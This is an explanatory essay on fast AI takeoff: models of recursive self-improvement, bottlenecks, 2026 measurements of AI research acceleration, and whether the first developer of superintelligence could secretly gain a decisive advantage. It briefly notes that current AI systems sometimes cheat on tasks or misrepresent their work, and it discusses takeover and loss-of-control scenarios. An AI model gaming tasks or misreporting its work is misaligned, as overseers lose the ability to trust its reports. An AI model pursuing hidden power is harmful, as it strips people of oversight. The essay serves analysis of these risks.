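# Fast takeoff and the first developer of superintelligence: decisive advantage, secrecy and sudden release

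## The argument and the terms it uses

A fast takeoff is a transition, within months or less, from AI that roughly matches human experts to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. For people who expect one, it matters a great deal who develops superintelligence first, because everyone else may have no time to catch up, or even to find out. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for nearly two decades over whether the first developer could then dominate the world, and whether the world would have any warning. In 2025 and 2026, as AI companies began to hand their own research over to AI, these became practical questions for the people who run those companies.

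### Models, training and weights

The AI systems in this argument are models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or other data and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are current frontier developers.

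What a model can do depends on an enormous set of numbers, its weights. Training is the work of setting them. The developer feeds the model data and practice problems, and thousands of chips adjust the weights again and again towards better answers. One training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

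Running a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Each copy needs only a small share of the chips that training needed, so a developer can run a great many copies at once. Much of the case for fast takeoff depends on this. A human expert takes decades to raise and can't be copied, but a developer with a model as good as an expert researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer with the computing power of 2026 could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming running costs stay near present levels, compared with the thousands of people these companies employ.

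Weights are also just files. Whoever copies them has the model, and needs only suitable chips to run it.

A developer can do all this without announcing it. When a training run ends, the developer's staff can start using the new model the same day to write code or design experiments for its successor, while customers go on using the older one. This practice is called internal deployment. A developer has ordinary reasons to delay selling the model, such as testing it, building safeguards against misuse, or keeping scarce chips for its own research. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems that matter most for AI research are used inside the companies first, so a developer could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.

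### Takeoff, and the clocks people use for it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to being superintelligent. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. Takeoff can be short or long, and an intelligence explosion is one possible reason for it to be short, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. AI could speed up AI research considerably and still take five years to reach superintelligence.

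The best-known definition of a fast takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People now use "fast" more loosely, for anything that takes months or less, most of which Bostrom would have called moderate.

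In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure of takeoff speed, based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. (Likewise, a slow takeoff should have an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. At the ordinary growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes some 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore still includes a period in which the economy grows about six times as fast as usual.

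Different definitions of takeoff speed can classify the same events differently. Suppose improving AI raises world economic growth to 20% a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles output. In the fifth year, one laboratory goes from expert-level AI to superintelligence in three months, and world output doubles again within twelve months. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's bands, fast by the months-or-less standard, and slow by Christiano's test.

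Christiano's label has caused a good deal of confusion, and the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* is a complaint about it. "Slow" suggests that takeoff takes a long time, whereas Christiano's test is whether progress is smooth. A smooth takeoff could well finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful intermediate systems would already be helping to build the next ones. Output is also an awkward measure of when a developer gains power. A superintelligence that spends its first months inside a data centre adds little to world output, so a developer could seize control before the growth statistics changed.

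### Decisive advantage and singleton

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's phrase, is an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), from a reading guide to his 2014 book, defines it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and enforces a few rules, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

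A decisive strategic advantage may not lead to a singleton, because a state that has the advantage might decline to use it, leaving the world with many powers. Countries could also form a singleton by treaty without any of them having had such an advantage.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about a first developer of superintelligence consists of several linked claims, and people who share it often accept only some of them.

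1. Takeoff is fast. Once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, they build better systems, which do the research better still, and superintelligence follows within months.
2. The first developer keeps or widens its lead. It begins to accelerate before its rivals do, and it puts each improvement to work on the next one while they are still catching up with the last.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage before others can respond. Superintelligence gives its holder weapons, defences or some other means of control faster than rivals can copy it, bargain over it or stop it.
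4. The world learns late or all at once. The decisive steps happen inside the developer, and outsiders hear of them when they are nearly over.
5. That suddenness is dangerous. Governments and rivals have had no time to prepare, and what they do in haste may be worse than what they would have done with warning.

A fast takeoff would favour the leader because it can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose takeoff lasts six months and the nearest rival follows the same path three months behind. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is halfway through its own six months but has probably covered much less than half the distance, since progress accelerates towards the end. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, according to Grace's summary: a second project can begin its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first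 finishes. If takeoff lasted ten years, a three-month lead would hardly matter. It is therefore important to specify whether a "lead" is measured in time or capability, because the leader in the six-month example stays three months ahead throughout while its lead in capability grows from small to vast.

The rival still arrives three months later, so unless the leader's lead in time also grows, the leader has only those three months to turn superior AI into control over everyone else. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on how quickly it can turn intelligence into power, which is a separate question from how quickly AI improves.

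Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found the first three premises in the public statements of many experts and company heads, and called this set of views the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The leader eventually becomes able to neutralise its opponents' defences with little effort, and can then hold its position for good. The doctrine also depends on the assumption that the developer can control what it has built. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and extent of AI progress, but they reject that assumption and expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject the argument at a much earlier step. They expect AI to take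 over many or most human tasks without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others.

The premises about surprise are independent of the premises about power. A government might follow every week of the takeoff and still watch the leader win. A company might also hide its progress for a year, lose its lead within weeks of the news coming out, and never dominate anyone, yet the shock of the news could still set off a crisis. Chan and colleagues describe one way such a crisis could start. If a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals would have a reason to threaten or attack it first.

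They also list ways in which the chain could break. Shortages of chips or data, or the length of training runs, could slow progress. Capabilities could spread to other developers. Even a superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators before it could change much in the physical world. And AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

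### Arrival, disclosure and release

When people speak of the day superintelligence "comes out", they combine three events. Arrival is when a developer first has the capability internally, disclosure is when outsiders learn of it, and release is when outsiders can use it.

Tern Labs, an invented company, finishes training a new model on 3 March. Within days its staff discover that the model can complete a week-long research project overnight. The capability has arrived, and perhaps two hundred people know. Tern sets ten thousand copies to work on the next model. It briefs officials in its country's capital on 10 May, and a newspaper prints the story on 20 June. Both are disclosures, to different audiences, but nobody outside Tern can use the model yet. In September forty banks and software firms get access, which is a restricted release. In November Tern opens the model to all customers,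 which is a general release. By then the model is eight months old and Tern's researchers have moved on to its successor.

The events don't have to happen in that order. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights in April, it can use the model before Tern's own government knows the model exists. Tern might also disclose the model and release it on the same morning, or never release it. Real developers already have gaps between such events. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was soon briefing officials in Washington on a more powerful model, Astra.

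A fast takeoff is different from a sudden surprise. A takeoff that lasts three years will look instantaneous to a public that hears of it on the last day. An official who follows a three-month takeoff week by week will not be surprised, but may have very little time to act.

### How the argument developed

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines, and those would design better ones again. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He left open how long it would take and who would own the machine. Forty years later, Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI, or in machines that build things atom by atom, could use it to keep others from catching up, and that a singleton might result.

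The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the first long dispute over the first developer of superintelligence on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better tools, until it could suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he gave was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that improve each other, and whose team in 1968 showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of the team's funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually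 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools left the researchers' own minds largely unchanged. He argued that if the tool is a mind, each improvement makes the researcher better, and the firm no longer depends on the outside world for most of its progress. He thought a single AI might go from limited intelligence to superintelligence in under a week. Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The two never agreed, and Hanson thought they differed most over locality, meaning whether one small group could race ahead by its own efforts or the whole economy would advance together.

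Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the question to a far wider audience in 2014. Bostrom observed that leaders in past technology races had been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, so a takeoff shorter than that lead could be over before anyone else's had begun. Christiano replied in a guest piece for Grace's reading guide that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, and that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. The 2018 essay that contained the four-year test gave another reason for doubt, arguing that a weaker version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker versions should already have transformed the world before anyone builds the strong one.

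Then the laboratories began to automate their own work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Interest in the subject has also spread since 2008, and Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", an old name for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. Axios reported the remark in August and added that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

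## How fast progress could become once AI does AI research

Handing AI research over to AI would not necessarily cause an explosion in progress. Each improvement gives the developer better AI researchers but leaves harder discoveries to make, and the speed of takeoff depends on which effect is stronger. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since modeled the process and get an explosion only for some parameter values, and nobody has measured those parameters well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to use their models to develop the next ones anyway.

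### The loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Let A be the quality of a developer's software, roughly how much AI capability the developer gets out of a given stock of chips. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

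While people do the research, E grows about as fast as a company can hire. Under full automation the researchers are copies of the software they are improving, so E depends on A. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power that each copy needs. The same chips then run twice as many copies, so A has doubled and E has doubled with it. Suppose instead that the improvement makes training more efficient. The developer then gets more capable researchers, though no more of them, and Chan and colleagues assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They concede that this may be wrong. In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

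dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls, however many automated researchers the developer started with.

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages over three subfields of AI and make r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long as the last. At present, software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings.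 Rounding up to nine, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Modest changes in the exponents greatly change this result. If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings take more than six years.

The equation also can't hold indefinitely. In the fast case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months, at which point the software would be infinitely good. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited, and that r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The example may also understate early progress, because it begins at today's pace and leaves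 out any jump when the automated workforce starts. The estimate that this workforce would number in the millions comes from dividing the 10 trillion or so tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that models use on a research task of up to eight hours. The result is about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

### What the estimates of r are worth

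Estimating r means comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If effort doubled while software quality quadrupled, r is 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the values in the worked example, and it uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) include values on both sides of it, with one running from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71. The last interval is wide enough to include both progress that soon stalls and progress much faster than in the worked example.

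Economists have found diminishing returns to research in every field they have examined. Farming, chipmaking and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. AI may be different because its discoveries would also expand its research workforce. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the workforce that much within months or years.

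The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when developers were also buying far more chips, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on those chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise r.

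Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the work that produced them. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. They estimated annual growth (as continuous rates) at about 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight among the inputs. Dividing output growth by input growth gives an r of 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, which is just below the threshold. Counting papers had put r well above it.

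The usual model treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of extra researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and even infinite copies of GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019, would not make much progress. If a few brilliant researchers can do what no number of mediocre ones can, then gains in capability matter more than the model assumes, and progress could be faster. But intelligence may also be harder to improve than efficiency, and Ho and Whitfill note that measuring output as intelligence could lower r.

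### Bottlenecks that the simple equation leaves out

AI researchers test ideas by training models and measuring the results, which requires chips. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how far thinking can replace experiments. The answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, then according to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data available indicate that a software-driven explosion is not possible. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, because they make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion. However, developers already extrapolate from very small runs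 to very large ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

Ho and Whitfill consider a common formula in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output. If the supply of computing power stays fixed, a third of r must exceed 1 to keep the loop from fading. Under these assumptions, all their central estimates fall below 1, and the loop fades in every field they studied.

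Under a stricter formula, extra thinking speeds up progress only up to a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a version in which the two inputs depend moderately on each other (ρ = −0.2, in economists' notation). If both inputs get equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of 2^5, or about 30, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days.

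Data could run short too. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and human experts may have little to teach a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. The same approach suits AI research, since an automated researcher can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved. It suits biology much less, because feedback there comes from slow and expensive experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, giving a developer a kind of intelligence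 explosion but not superintelligence.

Tasks that AI can't do yet limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the research instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Research then goes at most ten times as fast, and improvements to the AI don't speed it up further until the AI can take over some of the remaining tenth. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and the same co-authors found in July 2026 that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle still set off an explosion. This result is theoretical, and there is no good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do, or for how long. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

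Long training runs are a different obstacle, because extra labour can't remove the wait. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) objects that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, when an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. Suppose a system starts at A = 1 and each generation adds A². If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one generation time. If it happens in separate steps, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and remains finite after any finite number of steps.

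For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling took two years, the faster AI would complete the second in one year and the third in six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

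Under Ord's argument, the 19-month projection no longer reaches infinity, but growth is still explosive. In the stepwise example, with a three-month training run for each generation, A grows 1,806-fold in a year, and growth of this kind is still faster than any exponential. Developers can also benefit from an improvement without waiting for a full training run, by fine-tuning an existing model or giving it better tools, both of which take less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

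### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

All of this concerns full automation, which no developer has reached. Cunningham and colleagues consider the situation today, when people still do much of the work, and define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their account, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. Existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1% through both routes combined.

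To quantify this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On their calibration, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but rising. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two of the nine authors call the calibration very loose. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

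The pace of progress won't settle whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one new case. A developer's self-improvement loop could pass the equivalent threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress could also be very fast for other reasons, such as more chips, while the loop stays below the threshold.

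### What the measurements show

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes helped start it in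 late 2025.

The strongest evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no visible bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Outsiders would need that analysis to judge the objections about chips and data. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. A sustained acceleration shows only when the unreleased models are included.

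*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a speed-up for individual researchers that is several times larger. Progress comes from better algorithms and more chips, so if the supply of chips grows as before, all of the acceleration must come from algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half to two-thirds of progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments also need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The calculation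 depends on a very simple formula, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

This is compatible with the finding that the loop doesn't sustain itself yet. A large improvement in tools could double the pace of progress without causing further acceleration, and the pace could even fall again as new ideas get harder to find. By Cotra's reasoning, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

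Anthropic's figures suggest that AI's help with AI research is growing. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI's researchers are also using AI more. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. His best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, which may not reflect how much it helps them.

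Cunningham and colleagues say AI might still need people partly because it lacks research taste, the sense of what is worth trying. Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring it. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. An automated pipeline has also come up with ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than for the main programme. Better taste would also ease the chip bottleneck, because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments needs fewer chips. But current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in.

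Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had passed the early warning threshold the company had at the time, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In a securities filing that Cotra quotes, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress.

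Outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading. More testing may not fix this, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

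### Forecasts, and the case for a slower course

The fastest forecasts extend the recent trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, and project that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that none of the listed bottlenecks starts to limit progress.

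Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress after AI research is fully automated, with computing power held constant. It finds that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. That may or may not be enough to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence, because nobody knows how many years of progress at the recent pace separate the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring about a century's worth of progress across technology as a whole in less than ten years.

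Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite papers Erdil co-wrote, among others, for two of the reasons to doubt a quick explosion. One is that a shortage of high-quality data could hold capabilities back. The other is that past returns to software research were too weak to sustain an acceleration without some further feedback, so it would depend on how much AI systems add by doing the research.

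Others doubt that AI will become superhuman at AI research in the way the argument requires. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that models were becoming more reliable at many tasks at once but not pulling far ahead in any one, so software would "still be software", with much the same constraints. However, AI has sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work, which is evidence against this view, at least for choosing what to try.

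Factors outside the laboratory could also slow progress. Software has historically improved alongside growing computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply of computing power. They add that political and regulatory constraints could considerably delay the use of the technology, even if the loop becomes self-sustaining.

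## Whether the first developer would pull away from its rivals

The first developer to automate its research has a head start, which could grow, hold steady or disappear. People disagree about which is likely, partly because some measure the lead in calendar time and others in capability.

### A fixed lag and a growing gap

In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, AI software first takes 4.5 months to double in quality, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Now add an invented rival with the same chips, which follows the same path three months later. At the start, three months is two-thirds of a doubling, so the leader's software is 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as good as the rival's. The lag stays the same after that, but the ratio grows:

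| Month | Leader's software | Rival's software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 32 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 128 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 17 | 512 | 36 | 14 |

By month 17, after nine doublings, the leader is improving slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start, and its software is about 14 times as good as the rival's. If both have the same number of chips, this is like the leader having 14 times as many automated researchers. The rival will have equally good software in month 20.

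This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the returns to research effort, r, stay at about 1.39 and that neither developer learns from the other. No one knows how much software 14 times as good would help in a cyberattack or a war.

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a constant three-month lag covers a shrinking fraction of a doubling, and the two developers' software becomes nearly equal. If r is exactly 1, the leader's software stays 1.6 times as good as the rival's. A lead in capability therefore grows by itself only when r is above 1. For the lead in calendar time to grow too, the leader needs some further advantage, such as more chips.

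### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

The illustration leaves out other developers. In a gradual takeoff, thousands of companies and laboratories would improve AI at the same time and borrow from one another. Many people conclude that nobody could get far ahead, since a single project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, yet he still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

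He began with military history, arguing that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

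Kokotajlo then used a simple model to show how one project could build such a lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. Each project publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, while the leading project discovers 50 and its closest rival 40, and both hoard all of theirs. After three years the leader has 3,150 ideas and the rival has 3,120. The leader produces under 5% of the world's ideas, but its lead over the rival grows by 10 ideas a year.

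He thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks more than one company does. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company funded it.

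Other countries or companies might also form a coalition and withhold their research from the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so a research coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that could win. That may be true, but if the coalition won, the original leader would have lost.

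In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. In the example above, the leader is 30 ideas ahead after three years, but the rival gains access to 1,040 ideas a year and can make up 30 in about eleven days. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the rival can make up the same 30 ideas in about one day. To keep its lead in time constant, the leader has to grow its hoard as fast as everyone's rate of discovery grows.

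Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, representing public research, blows on both cars and provides 90% of the front car's acceleration, the distance still grows slightly but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that if most of the leader's progress comes from outside the project, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

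Even with this correction, the leader could still pull away from its rivals. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he didn't agree that a company could. The correction also matters much less in a fast takeoff driven by one company's own automated researchers, because most of the leader's progress then comes from its own research.

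A reader of the review asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The question still matters because, if victory depends on how much better the leader's technology is, a three-month lead that amounts to a 14-fold difference in software could be decisive, provided the leader can turn it into power before the rival catches up.

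### How rivals catch up

Copying helps a follower most when it is far behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that stops improving and a follower that keeps improving. The gap, G, then shrinks at the rate a + δG, where a is the progress from the follower's own research and δG is the progress from copying the leader. δG falls as the gap closes, because less remains to copy.

Suppose the leader is 6 units of progress ahead, and the follower gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. The follower is now where the leader was six months ago. But if the leader stops, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, because copying slows as the gap shrinks, falling to 0.4 units a month once the gap has halved. These numbers fit the paper's main scenario, which has a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Both figures are assumptions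 that the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

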